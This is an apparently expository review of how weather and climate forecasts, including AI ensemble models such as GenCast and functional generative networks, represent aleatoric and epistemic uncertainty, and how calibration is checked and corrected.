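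Developers combine several models to represent epistemic uncertainty as well. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) applies the law of total variance to a set of models that each predict a mean and a variance for power output.

Whether uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic depends on what each model can output. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) uses the same noise variance σ² for every input in its experiments, so any part of the predicted spread that changes with the input counts as epistemic. If outcomes were noisier in winter than in summer, such a model could only represent the extra winter noise as epistemic uncertainty.

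A variance for each place doesn't show whether errors at neighbouring places are correlated. Forecasters need to know this to estimate the chance of heavy rain across a whole river basin, so a learned weather model has to produce complete sample forecasts.

### Diffusion sampling

GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, produces sample forecasts by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) explain in *GenCast* that each 12-hour step begins with a map of pure noise. The network refines the noise in 20 stages, guided by the two most recent weather states, until it becomes a plausible change in the weather. GenCast adds that change to the current state and starts the next step with new noise. After 30 steps it has a 15-day forecast, and repeating the process with different noise produces another ensemble member. GenCast was significantly more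 skilful than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

GenCast's noise represents everything about the next state that the two previous states don't determine, including the effects of motions too small for the data to show. It also represents errors in the training analyses, so it should already cover some uncertainty about the starting state.

Price and colleagues' trials with different starting states fit this explanation. When they started every member from the same pair of analyses, GenCast still worked relatively well, although a deterministic network would have produced identical members. Adding perturbations from the ensemble of data assimilations gave the best results beyond the shortest lead times. Adding further random perturbations made GenCast less skilful unless they were very small.

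Price and colleagues also made an ensemble from GraphCast, which is deterministic and gets all its spread from the starting states. It needed the extra perturbations and was still consistently overconfident. But they acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours ensembles with too little initial spread, because they scored the forecasts against a single analysis. At a lead time of zero, an ensemble would score best if all its members equalled that analysis, which would leave no uncertainty about the starting state.

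*Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) uses singular vectors to perturb the starting state of a learned, deterministic model once, and adds no noise afterwards. All of the spread comes from uncertainty about the starting state, so the ensemble leaves out the small-scale variation that GenCast samples at every step.

### Functional generative networks

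Functional generative networks (FGNs) use separate mechanisms for the two kinds of uncertainty. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, define aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that is irreducible "from the perspective of a model", and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model due to finite data and imperfect training. An FGN forecast works as follows:

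1. The developers train four networks separately, each from different random starting parameters. Each has about 180 million parameters.
2. To make an ensemble member, they choose one of the four networks and use it for the whole forecast.
3. At each six-hour step, they draw 32 random numbers, which change how strongly signals pass through the network's layers.
4. The altered network takes the two latest weather states and produces the next one. After 60 steps, the forecast reaches 15 days.
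5. They repeat this to get 14 members from each network, or 56 in total.

The random numbers have the same effect as shifting the network's parameters. If θ* stands for a network's average parameters and ε for the 32 numbers, the parameters at that step are

θ = θ* + Δε

where Δ is a matrix that the network learns in training. Each draw gives a slightly different function from today's weather to tomorrow's, which is why the networks are called "functional". The choice between the four networks represents epistemic uncertainty, and ε represents aleatoric uncertainty.

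Training uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards forecasts that are both accurate and suitably spread. Alet and colleagues draw two forecasts for each training case and, at every location, calculate

CRPS = (average distance of the two forecasts from the outcome) − (half the distance between them)

The score is zero, the best result, when the outcome falls between the two forecasts. Otherwise, it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer forecast. If a network's forecasts have too little spread, both will often fall on the same side of the outcome. If they have too much, both will sometimes land far away on the same side. On average, a network scores best when its spread matches the real range of outcomes.

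The score treats each location separately, so it doesn't directly reward realistic weather patterns. Unrelated forecasts for each town could score well and still combine into an unrealistic pattern, with storms and sunshine alternating from one town to the next. Alet and colleagues think FGNs avoid this because the same 32 numbers affect the whole globe. A forecast step contains 87 million values, but for a given network and starting weather it can vary in only 32 independent ways, so distant places have to vary together.

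A reviewer of a later paper on the method warned that such an ensemble could be calibrated at every point while distorting larger patterns, and could drift into unrealistic weather over long forecasts (*Peer Review File*, 2026). The reviewer later wrote that the revisions had mostly dealt with these concerns. In the 2025 tests, FGN's advantage over GenCast was larger for regional averages (8.7%) than for single points (6.5%), which suggests that the larger patterns were realistic. However, some humidity maps contained faint honeycomb patterns, possibly because 32 numbers are too few.

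The four networks are a small and not quite random sample of the networks that fit the data. One network produced unstable forecasts, so the developers discarded it and trained a replacement. This was sensible for a forecasting service, but it removed some of the variation that the four networks are meant to represent. The networks also have the same design and training data, so they probably share errors.

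Running more forecasts from the same networks doesn't widen the sample of possible models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its FGN-based cyclone model produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 at a time in 2026. The supplement to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) shows that all 1,000 come from the same four networks, in nearly equal numbers. The larger ensemble covers rare draws of the noise much better, but it still samples only four possible models.

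### Dropout as forecast noise

Dropout can represent either kind of uncertainty. It switches off a random part of a network, which gives a slightly different network each time, so researchers, including Almeida and colleagues, often treat the resulting networks as an approximate sample from the posterior.

Cheon's Sonny-ENS uses dropout as a source of forecast noise. Its three small networks switch off a new random selection of their parts at every 12-hour step. Cheon trained them with the CRPS, so the variation from dropout came to match the range of real outcomes. With 17 members from each network, the ensemble beat ECMWF's on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time in 2022, and its average spread–skill ratio was 0.99.

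The noise interpretation fits this system better. If dropout represented ignorance of the right parameters, each member should keep the same parts switched off throughout the forecast, because the right parameters don't change from one day to the next. Unlimited training data would also remove that ignorance, but the network would still get a better CRPS by using dropout to reproduce the range of outcomes. Using one network instead of three made the score only 0.8% worse, so nearly all of the benefit came from dropout and its training. However, that test covered weather similar to the training data, where separately trained networks are most likely to agree.

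Cheon also traced where the spread begins and where it grows. Dropout disturbed the network's internal signals 3.8 times as much within 20° of the equator as beyond 45°. But over three days, the spread in the large-scale flow grew about fourfold near 50°N and by only half at the equator. This growth pattern closely matched a standard measure of how readily storms develop (a correlation of 0.91). The network had therefore learned to amplify disturbances in realistic places, even though the disturbances were artificial. Because the spread grew most far from where the disturbances were strongest, a map of an ensemble's spread doesn't show where the uncertainty came from.

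### Pangu-Bayes

Pangu-Bayes uses Bayesian weights, so each network parameter has a probability distribution instead of a single value. In *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with a trained forecasting network and gave each parameter a normal distribution centred on its trained value. They then adjusted the centres and widths to fit past weather. Each draw from these distributions gives a complete network, which one ensemble member uses for the whole forecast.

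A smaller network generates the state perturbations. It uses the two latest weather states to predict the mean and standard deviation of a random change for each variable and place. Pangu-Bayes draws a change and adds it to the current state every six hours. Because it does this throughout the forecast, the perturbations represent more than uncertainty about the starting state. Eight parameter samples with six state perturbations each give 48 ensemble members.

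Pangu-Bayes and FGNs both draw random parameters. FGNs redraw them every six hours, and the FGN paper calls the resulting uncertainty aleatoric. Pangu-Bayes keeps them fixed, which fits the idea of one unknown true value, and its paper calls the uncertainty epistemic. However, the last stage of Pangu-Bayes's training adjusts both the parameter distributions and the state perturbations to improve the CRPS of the whole ensemble. This score depends on the total spread, not on how much each source contributes, so one source can make up for too little spread in the other, as dropout did in Aardvark.

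Hu and colleagues tested whether state perturbations and parameter samples help with different parts of a forecast. For 88 tropical cyclones from 2023, they compared the variation each produced from the same starting analyses.

| Result | Storms (of 88) |
|---|---|
| State perturbations gave the better track from at least one start | 69 |
| Parameter samples gave the better intensity from at least one start | 58 |
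| Both were true of the same start | 37 |

"At least one" is a weak criterion, because the forecasts started twice a day and a long-lived storm had many chances to meet it. If the two sources were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of doing better from any given start. A storm with three independent starts would then meet the criterion with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, which is 77 storms out of 88. Successive starts aren't independent, since they share much of their weather, but we can't conclude from the counts of 69 and 58 that either source was better on average.

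Hu and colleagues also measured the size of the differences, but only in cases where both results held for the same start. In those cases, state perturbations reduced track errors by about 27%, and parameter samples improved intensity scores by 2.5%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are biased because they chose cases that showed those differences. The intensity result is especially weak. One of its four measures, the average error in wind speed, was worse with parameter samples. The comparison also used intensities taken directly from the coarse global forecasts, which were much less skilful than those from the system's separate intensity module.

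State perturbations may affect forecasts of a cyclone's track and intensity differently. They vary the surrounding winds, which steer the cyclone, but intensity depends more on processes near the storm's core, which a global model represents poorly. In forecasts of Typhoon Mawar from 26 May 2023, the members with state perturbations showed its turn to the east earlier.

In the selected cases, parameter samples produced the wider range of storm positions at most lead times, but state perturbations gave the better tracks. A wide spread helps only if it extends towards tracks the storm might actually take. Even when parameter samples contribute most of the variance, better parameters might therefore not be what improves the tracks most.

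### Estimating the parts from a nested ensemble

To measure the contribution of each source, forecasters group the members. In a nested ensemble, the members of a group share one source of uncertainty, such as the network, and differ in another, such as the noise. Suppose that three networks each produce three forecasts of tomorrow's temperature in °C:

| Network | Forecasts | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
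| A | 7, 11, 12 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 4 |
| C | 12, 13, 17 | 14 | 7 |

The average variance within a group is 6, which estimates the part due to noise. The variance of the three means is

((10 − 12)² + (12 − 12)² + (14 − 12)²) / 2 = 4

But 4 is too high an estimate of the part due to the networks. Even if all three networks were identical, their means would differ because each averages only three noisy forecasts. An average of three forecasts with variance 6 has a variance of 6/3 = 2. The estimate for the networks is therefore

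4 − 6/3 = 2

and the total variance is 6 + 2 = 8. The networks account for 25% of it. Without the subtraction, the total would appear to be 10 and the networks' share 40%. The ordinary variance of all nine forecasts is 7.5, slightly too low, because forecasts from the same network aren't independent.

Hu and colleagues' published formula leaves out the subtraction. With six ensemble members for each parameter sample, this omission adds one-sixth of the state variance to the variance attributed to the parameters.

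The corrected estimate is very rough. If the noise is normally distributed, three identical networks would produce means at least this far apart about 22% of the time. The estimate can also be negative. With means of 11, 12 and 13 and the same noise, it would be 1 − 2 = −1, which forecasters usually report as zero. Adding members to each network reduces the sampling noise in the means, but a reliable estimate of how much networks differ requires more networks. With 250 members from each of four networks, the subtraction hardly changes the estimate, but the estimated variance between networks still has a typical error of about 80% of the true value.

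Two sources of uncertainty may also interact, so that their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. A storm might form only when a warm starting state is combined with a network that produces strong convection. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) pairs each starting perturbation with each random version of the model and reports the interaction as a third part of the variance. A nested ensemble, such as the one Almeida and colleagues used, can't separate the interaction from the variance within groups.

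### Refusing a single probability

All of these methods produce one predictive distribution. In the example above, six of the nine forecasts are at least 12 °C, so the pooled ensemble gives a 67% probability of reaching that temperature. Some engineers and statisticians object to averaging over epistemic uncertainty this way. The three networks individually give probabilities of 33%, 67% and 100%, so an analyst with no reason to prefer one could report the range from 33% to 100% instead.

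A probability box, or p-box, consists of two curves that give the lowest and highest probabilities that the outcome will fall below each value. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C, but its mean could be anywhere from 18 °C to 22 °C. The probability of a temperature above 22 °C is then between 2% and 50%. The curves are 4 °C apart, and this gap represents epistemic uncertainty, while the slope of each curve represents aleatoric uncertainty. Better knowledge of the mean would bring the curves together without making them steeper.

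The box also contains distributions that nobody proposed, such as ones that run along one curve and then cross to the other. An analyst can exclude these by specifying a set of distributions, called a credal set, that contains only the normal ones. Credal sets are more precise than p-boxes but often much harder to calculate with.

The main argument for both is that a single probability can conceal a lack of evidence. A Bayesian who thought the mean was either 18 °C or 22 °C, with equal probability, would give a 26% chance of a temperature above 22 °C. One who thought every mean from 18 °C to 22 °C equally likely would give 20%. Neither has evidence for how they weighted the means, but the range of 2% to 50% doesn't depend on those weights.

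Ranges are also useful when an analyst doesn't know how two risks are related. Suppose each of two rivers has a 10% chance of flooding this year. If the floods are independent, the chance that both flood is 1%. If the same storms cause both, it could be as high as 10%, and if one flood somehow prevented the other, it would be zero. An analyst who knows nothing about the connection can report 0–10%, whereas assuming independence could understate the risk tenfold.

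A coin of unknown bias shows how such a range can narrow with evidence. In one standard method, the imprecise beta model, the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses lies between

k / (n + 1) and (k + 1) / (n + 1)

Before any tosses, the range for the probability of heads is 0 to 1. After 7 heads in 10 tosses it is 0.64 to 0.73, and after 700 in 1,000 it is 0.699 to 0.700. If the coin is known to be fair, the probability is exactly one half from the start. The two forecasters in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, who both gave even odds, would therefore give different answers if they reported ranges.

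Bayesians can reply that their method already distinguishes those two forecasters, because it gives them different distributions for the number of heads in the next 100 tosses. The forecaster who knows that the coin is fair expects 50 heads with a standard deviation of 5. The one who considers every bias equally likely also expects 50, but with a standard deviation of 29. A forecaster can show this ignorance by reporting the posterior over the coin's bias along with the probability of heads.

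They can also object that the limits of a range are as much a matter of judgement as a prior. In the temperature example, the range allows a mean of 21.9 °C but rules out 22.1 °C, which is oddly precise for a forecaster who claims not to know the mean. The imprecise beta model has a similar hidden choice, because it gives the prior the same weight as one toss. If the prior had the weight of two tosses, the range after 7 heads in 10 would be 0.58 to 0.75. If the weight had no limit, the range would stay at 0 to 1 after any number of tosses, because some prior would always outweigh them.

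A range of probabilities may also fail to settle a decision. If protecting crops from heat is worthwhile whenever the chance of exceeding 22 °C is above 20%, a farmer given a range of 2% to 50% needs another rule to decide, such as preparing for the worst case. Choosing that rule is another judgement, and always preparing for the worst can be expensive.

The Bayesian reply is convincing for daily weather, because forecasters can check and correct their probabilities. An engineer designing a flood barrier to last a century can't do this, so a range of probabilities is worth reporting alongside the single one, to show how much the estimated risk depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to test.

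## Why does a calibrated forecast need both?

A single outcome can rarely prove a probability wrong. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain may have been right even if the day stays dry, so forecasters check calibration over many forecasts. These checks measure total uncertainty, whatever its source, and a forecast that leaves out either the aleatoric or the epistemic part understates that total.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

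The simplest check of calibration is coverage. A forecaster gives ranges that should contain the outcome 90% of the time, then counts how often they do. If they contain it only 80% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident.

A rank histogram tests a whole ensemble. For each forecast, the forecaster sorts the members from coldest to warmest and finds where the outcome falls among them. With fifty members, there are 51 possible places, including the two ends. If the outcome behaves like one more member, it should land in each place equally often, which gives a flat histogram. It should then fall outside the ensemble about 4% of the time. An ensemble that is too narrow tends to give a U shape, one that is too wide gives a hump in the middle, and a biased one gives a slope.

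Forecasters can also compare an ensemble's spread with its error. If its n members come from the same distribution as the outcome, the average squared error of their mean should be (n + 1)/n times their average variance. The extra 1/n arises because the mean of a few members differs slightly from the mean of the distribution. The factor is 1.02 for 50 members and 1.2 for five. Forecasters who check against measurements also have to subtract the instruments' error variance from the average squared error, or a good ensemble will seem too narrow.

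The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which developers used to train several of the AI ensembles described above, rewards calibration and sharpness together. The formula given above for FGNs uses two draws from the forecast, and averaging it over all possible pairs gives

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are the two draws. Lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true distribution, and for a single best guess the CRPS is just the size of the error.

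### Forecasts that pass the checks and are still poor

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compares four imaginary forecasters over 10,000 simulated days. Each day has a state μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is μ plus random noise with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and gives the long-run distribution every day. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but splits the probability equally between the correct distribution and one shifted up or down by 1. The fourth forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each day's forecast to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are always too low, and the third's are unbiased but too wide.

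| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four forecasts have nearly perfect coverage and almost flat histograms, so only their widths and CRPS distinguish them. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

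The climatological forecaster is calibrated because the forecast variance of 2 includes 1 for the noise and 1 for not knowing μ. A forecaster who also didn't know μ but allowed only for the noise would be overconfident.

*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns that a U-shaped histogram doesn't always mean the ensemble has too little variability. For example, an ensemble that is too warm in summer and too cold in winter can produce a U shape even if its spread is right.

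Comparing spread with error has a similar weakness, as Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, prove. Suppose that the predictable part of a day's temperature varies around normal with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and chance adds another 2 °C. A model exaggerates the predictable part by half. The error variance of its ensemble mean is then

(0.5 × 4)² + 2² = 8

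If the ensemble's variance is also 8, its spread matches its error, and the rank histogram is flat if the distributions are Gaussian. But on days when the predictable part is 8 °C above normal, the ensemble mean is 12 °C above normal, and the outcome falls below that mean 98% of the time.

The fault is visible in the long-run variance, which is 6² + 8 = 44 for single members but only 4² + 2² = 20 for real temperatures. Dirkson and Buehner recommend comparing the long-run mean and variance of the members with those of the real weather, and checking that members correlate with the outcome as strongly as with each other. They note that forecasting centres often tune their ensembles on spread and error alone. If this model's ensemble had started with a variance of 4, a centre tuning this way would have judged it too narrow and widened it to 8. Shrinking the exaggerated mean would have been better,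 because the original variance of 4 would then have been correct.

### Leaving out one part, or counting it twice

Suppose that a temperature forecast has an aleatoric variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 5, and that both kinds of error are normally distributed and independent. The total variance is 9, so a 95% interval should extend 1.96 × 3, or about 5.9 °C, either side of the mean. An interval built from the aleatoric part alone extends only 1.96 × 2, or 3.9 °C. More generally, if an interval includes a share f of the true variance, it covers

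2Φ(1.96 √f) − 1

of the outcomes, where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Variance used | Total | 95% interval (°C) | Outcomes covered | Average CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric only | 4 | ±3.9 | 81% | 1.75 |
| Epistemic only | 5 | ±4.4 | 86% | 1.72 |
| Both | 9 | ±5.9 | 95% | 1.69 |
| Both, aleatoric counted twice | 13 | ±7.1 | 98% | 1.71 |
| Both, epistemic counted twice | 14 | ±7.3 | 99% | 1.72 |

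Leaving out epistemic uncertainty raises the miss rate from 5% to 19%. The CRPS rises by only about 3%, so a forecaster who checked the average score but not the coverage could easily overlook the problem.

Developers can easily count the same uncertainty twice when they combine methods. Suppose they set the noise variance from the past errors of an ensemble's average forecast. Those errors already include the effect of imperfect parameters, so the noise variance is 9. If the developers then add the variance between models, which is 5, they get 14. Outcomes will rarely fall outside their intervals, but users will prepare for extremes that are less likely than the forecast implies.

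Ensembles can be too wide for other reasons. *Systematic Bias in the Magnitude of Ensemble Spread?* (Palmer, 2017) discusses a claim by Eade and colleagues that ensemble forecasts for seasons to decades ahead have too much spread, particularly around the North Atlantic, and so underestimate how predictable the real climate is.

The 95% in the table is an average over everything the forecaster doesn't know. Aleatoric errors change from day to day, but the error from a wrong parameter may stay the same for years. If that error is zero, the full interval covers 99.7% of outcomes. If it is 4.5 °C, or two epistemic standard deviations, the same interval covers only about 76%. A forecaster can therefore allow correctly for epistemic uncertainty and still have poor coverage with one particular model, even though coverage averaged over many models or many separate problems would be 95%.

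### A test in a small artificial atmosphere

Mansfield and Christensen tested what each part contributes in Lorenz 96, the simple model atmosphere in which other researchers looked for the butterfly effect. Their version has eight large-scale variables arranged in a circle, with 32 small-scale variables attached to each. The large-scale variables follow

dXₖ/dt = −Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₋₂ − Xₖ₊₁) − Xₖ + F + Uₖ

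Here F is a constant external forcing, set to 20, and Uₖ is the combined effect of the small-scale variables. The full system stood in for the real world. The forecast model left out the small-scale variables and used a neural network to estimate Uₖ from Xₖ.

The same Xₖ can occur with many arrangements of the small-scale variables, so Uₖ varies even when Xₖ is known. Mansfield and Christensen treat this variation as aleatoric. Their network predicts a mean and a variance for Uₖ. The variance can change with Xₖ because the training data are noisier at large values. Like Pangu-Bayes, the network also has Bayesian weights, so its roughly 500 uncertain parameters represent epistemic uncertainty. They trained it on 800 samples, from eight places at 100 separate times.

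On the training data, epistemic uncertainty was small except at extreme values of Xₖ, where there were few samples. Surprisingly, more training data didn't reduce it much. Some of it may come from the approximate method used to fit the parameter distributions, because a more exact method gave less epistemic uncertainty and about the same total uncertainty.

### Weather forecasts in Lorenz 96

For the weather test, Mansfield and Christensen chose 100 starting states and ran 50 members from each. They ran one ensemble that sampled only the noise, one that sampled only the parameters, and one that sampled both.

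When they drew new values independently at every step, all three ensembles were too narrow. A step represents only about 36 minutes of weather, so the random errors mostly cancelled before they could affect the large-scale variables. Real small-scale variations last longer. Mansfield and Christensen therefore made each step's noise e depend on the last:

eₜ₊₁ = φeₜ + new noise

The estimate of φ from the data is 0.985, so the noise persists for between one and two days. Over many steps, the variance of the accumulated noise is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), or about 132, times that of independent noise of the same size, so the accumulated error is typically 11 or 12 times as large.

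With correlated noise, spread closely matched error, and the error of the ensemble mean grew more slowly. The noise-only ensemble had almost exactly the same spread as the ensemble that sampled both noise and parameters, while the parameter-only ensemble was still too narrow. When the network instead used the same noise variance for every value of Xₖ, the ensembles that included correlated noise became slightly too wide. Calibration therefore depended on when the noise was large and how long it lasted, as well as on its average size.

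Mansfield and Christensen infer that the two sources aren't fully independent and that forecasters can ignore the epistemic part at this range. The second conclusion is better supported. Variances add, so even an independent source with a third of the other's spread would raise the total spread by only about 5%, which would be hard to see on a graph.

### Climate projections in Lorenz 96

A climate forecast describes how the system behaves over many years, including after F changes. Mansfield and Christensen ran the model for the equivalent of about 14 years with F at 20, 16 and 24, though they had trained the network only at 20. They added ensembles in which each member kept one set of parameters throughout.

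In many of the comparisons, sampling uncertainty made little difference. The model without randomness reproduced the long-run distribution of the large-scale variables well, apart from slightly too few extremes. When F changed, the ensembles that sampled uncertainty did no better, except that fixed parameters combined with correlated noise slightly improved the extremes.

The benefit appeared in a slower feature. The large-scale variables tend to form either one or two waves around the circle, and they switch between these regimes. In the full system, the one-wave pattern dominates 38% of the time. Mansfield and Christensen measured this in 50 ensemble members from each of ten starting states.

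The noise-only ensemble was overconfident. Nearly all its members spent too little time in the one-wave regime, and their spread was narrower after 14 years than after three. Over a long run, short-lived noise averages out and leaves only the error from the parameters that all the members share. At F = 16 in particular, the ensemble's range did not include the true proportion of time spent in that regime.

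The members with fixed parameters gave a wider range, which included the truth and didn't shrink with time. But some of them stayed in one regime for unrealistically long periods. An ensemble could therefore have about the right spread of long-run averages and still be wrong about how long a regime lasts, which would matter to anyone planning for droughts. Adding noise to the fixed parameters helped those members switch regimes, so the combined ensemble covered the truth and behaved more realistically.

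Mansfield and Christensen then used the runs to narrow down the parameters. After about three years at F = 20, they kept only the members whose regime proportion was within one standard deviation of the truth. That left six members of the parameter-only ensemble and ten of the combined one. By year 14, both groups were centred on the truth with much less spread.

This was an easy test, because it continued the runs used to choose the members. The changed forcings were a harder test. The parameter-only group moved closer to the truth at both F = 16 and F = 24. The combined group improved at F = 16, with estimates slightly too low, but hardly improved at F = 24. With so few members, these differences are only suggestive.

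The experiment leaves out structural error, since every member uses the same network design and the same equations for the large-scale variables. A real climate model also has the structural errors described above, which no parameter setting removes, so its epistemic uncertainty would probably be larger. Averaging should still remove short-lived noise, but not fixed errors.

### The main source changes with lead time

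Real climate projections show a similar shift. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) compared 15 global climate models, each run with three future emissions scenarios. They fitted a smooth curve to each model's temperatures. Variation around the curve measures internal variability, meaning natural fluctuations such as a run of cool years. Differences between the models' curves measure model uncertainty, and differences between the scenario averages measure scenario uncertainty.

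| Decade being forecast | Main sources of uncertainty in regional temperature |
|---|---|
| First | Internal variability (40–60% of the total in most regions) and differences between models |
| Fourth | Differences between models, with over 70% of the variance at high latitudes |
| Ninth | Emissions scenarios over much of the globe, but still differences between models at high latitudes |

Internal variability hardly changes with lead time, while the other two sources of uncertainty grow. The expected warming grows as well, so the uncertainty is smallest relative to the warming partway through the century. This happens about 40 years after 2000 for the global average and about 65 years after 2000 for the British Isles, where natural fluctuations are larger.

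If internal variability is half the variance in the first decade, the coverage formula implies that a 95% interval that omits it covers about 83% of outcomes. In the fourth decade at high latitudes, an interval that omits model uncertainty covers about 72%. A climate service that represented either source alone would be overconfident at some lead time.

*Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with seven models, each run many times from different starting states. Averaging one model's runs isolates its response to emissions without a fitted curve. The global pattern was similar, and the possible bias in the original method was less than 20%. For smaller regions, such as the British Isles, the bias could reach 50%, because a fitted curve can include slow natural fluctuations in the warming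 trend. Lehner and colleagues also found that model uncertainty was often larger in the newer generation of climate models than in the previous one.

*Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) labels natural variability aleatoric and differences between models epistemic. This is roughly right, but Hawkins and Sutton expected better measurements of the ocean's initial state to reduce the uncertainty from natural variability over the next decade or so, which would make part of it epistemic at that range.

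Uncertainty about future emissions is neither clearly aleatoric nor clearly epistemic. Mansfield and Christensen count it as mainly epistemic, because nobody knows what emissions will be. Lehner and colleagues call it irreducible from the standpoint of climate science, and point out that emissions scenarios are not assigned probabilities. Without probabilities, a projection for the 2090s can be calibrated only for a given scenario.

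### El Niño forecasts inside and outside the training climate

A forecaster can be well calibrated today and overconfident in a different climate. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, studied this for El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that alternates with a cool phase, La Niña. They used one climate model's simulations of 1850 to 2100, with high future emissions. Their neural networks received three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds, and gave probabilities for four categories, from La Niña to El Niño, up to 24 months ahead.

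One study trained three sets of 100 networks, one on the years 1850–1949, one on 1850–2024 and one on 1850–2098, then tested them all on separate simulations. For each forecast, it measured aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the networks' probabilities and epistemic uncertainty as how much the networks disagreed.

Averaging the forecasts of several networks helps most when the networks disagree. The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two networks give 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is better by 0.01, the variance of the two probabilities. The gain is the same if the event doesn't happen.

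Within the 1850–1949 climate, each pooled ensemble beat each of its own networks on average over all lead times, and most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20 networks. Even two years ahead, the ensembles picked the right category at least 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The aleatoric estimates also made physical sense, because they rose for forecasts that passed through the northern spring, when El Niño is known to be hard to predict.

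At short lead times, however, pooling made the forecasts too cautious. The individual networks were well calibrated, so their probabilities already allowed for their own errors. Averaging removed some of those errors but couldn't move the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% to match. In an extreme case, two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence both give a 70% chance to an event that normally happens half the time. Their average is 70%, but the combined evidence supports 84%.

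McAfee and Barnes corrected this with temperature scaling, which raises all the probabilities to the same power and rescales them to add up to 1. In the example, a power of 2 turns 70% and 30% into 84% and 16%.

Outside the training climate, from about 2040, the networks disagreed more at every lead time and their forecasts got worse. Both changes were larger for the networks that were not trained on data from the future climate. McAfee and Barnes had subtracted the average warming from the inputs, so the networks were reacting to changes in how much the ocean and winds vary.

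The aleatoric estimate gave a much weaker warning. It rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead, but less than the disagreement between networks did. Beyond about ten months, it fell slightly even as the individual networks' forecasts got worse, so a forecaster who relied on it would have narrowed forecasts that needed widening. Pooling the networks helped somewhat, because the pooled forecast deteriorated more slowly than the average network's.

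Disagreement among the networks doesn't measure the size of their errors, though. It rose by similar amounts whatever the Pacific's initial state, but performance fell most for forecasts that began during La Niña. Disagreement also can't detect a change in how El Niño responds to the same ocean conditions, because the inputs would resemble the training data. The future in this test came from the same climate model as the training data, and the real Pacific may differ from that model in ways that all 300 networks would miss.

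### Correcting the spread from past errors

If past forecasts have been too narrow, a forecaster can widen the next one by the right amount without knowing why. This is statistical post-processing, and it often works, so a practical forecaster might object that calibration doesn't require distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty.

Gneiting and colleagues describe a simple method for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. It takes the latest hourly wind speed as its forecast, then adds each of its 19 most recent errors to get 19 possible values, which serve as the forecast distribution. Over 5,136 forecasts, the 50% intervals covered 50.9% of outcomes and the 90% intervals covered 89.2%. The method doesn't model the weather or estimate either kind of uncertainty, but its recent errors contain both.

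Conformal prediction builds intervals with guaranteed coverage from a finished model's errors on cases it wasn't trained on. Suppose the forecaster has 99 such errors, sorted from smallest to largest in size. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any ordering of the cases would have been equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among all the errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th of the old errors is therefore at least 95%, so the prediction plus or minus that 95th error gives an interval with at least a 95% chance of containing the outcome. This holds however bad the model is and whatever the distribution of its errors.

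The guarantee holds only on average. Intervals that contained 99% of outcomes in summer and 91% in winter would still average 95% coverage. A forecaster can fit a separate correction for each season, but each correction is then based on fewer errors.

Correcting the spread can also destroy information. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examined temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra River. Post-processing could make the match between spread and skill as good as a perfect ensemble's, but doing so lost information in how the spread varied from one forecast to the next. Users can tell from that variation which days are unusually hard to predict.

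Post-processing is enough when the forecaster has errors from many recent forecasts to learn from, the next case resembles the past ones, and users want the quantity the forecaster has been checking. Daily temperature forecasts for a city usually meet these conditions, and an ensemble that has been roughly right about which days are easy or hard to predict needs only a modest correction.

An interval corrected using past errors fails when one part of the uncertainty changes and the other doesn't. In the earlier example, past errors have a variance of 9, so the corrected interval is ±5.9 °C. Suppose the climate moves into unfamiliar conditions, where the aleatoric variance is still 4 but the epistemic variance rises from 5 to 12. The total is now 16, and the old interval covers 86% of outcomes. If better data instead removed the epistemic part, the old interval would cover 99.7% of outcomes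 and be about 50% wider than necessary.

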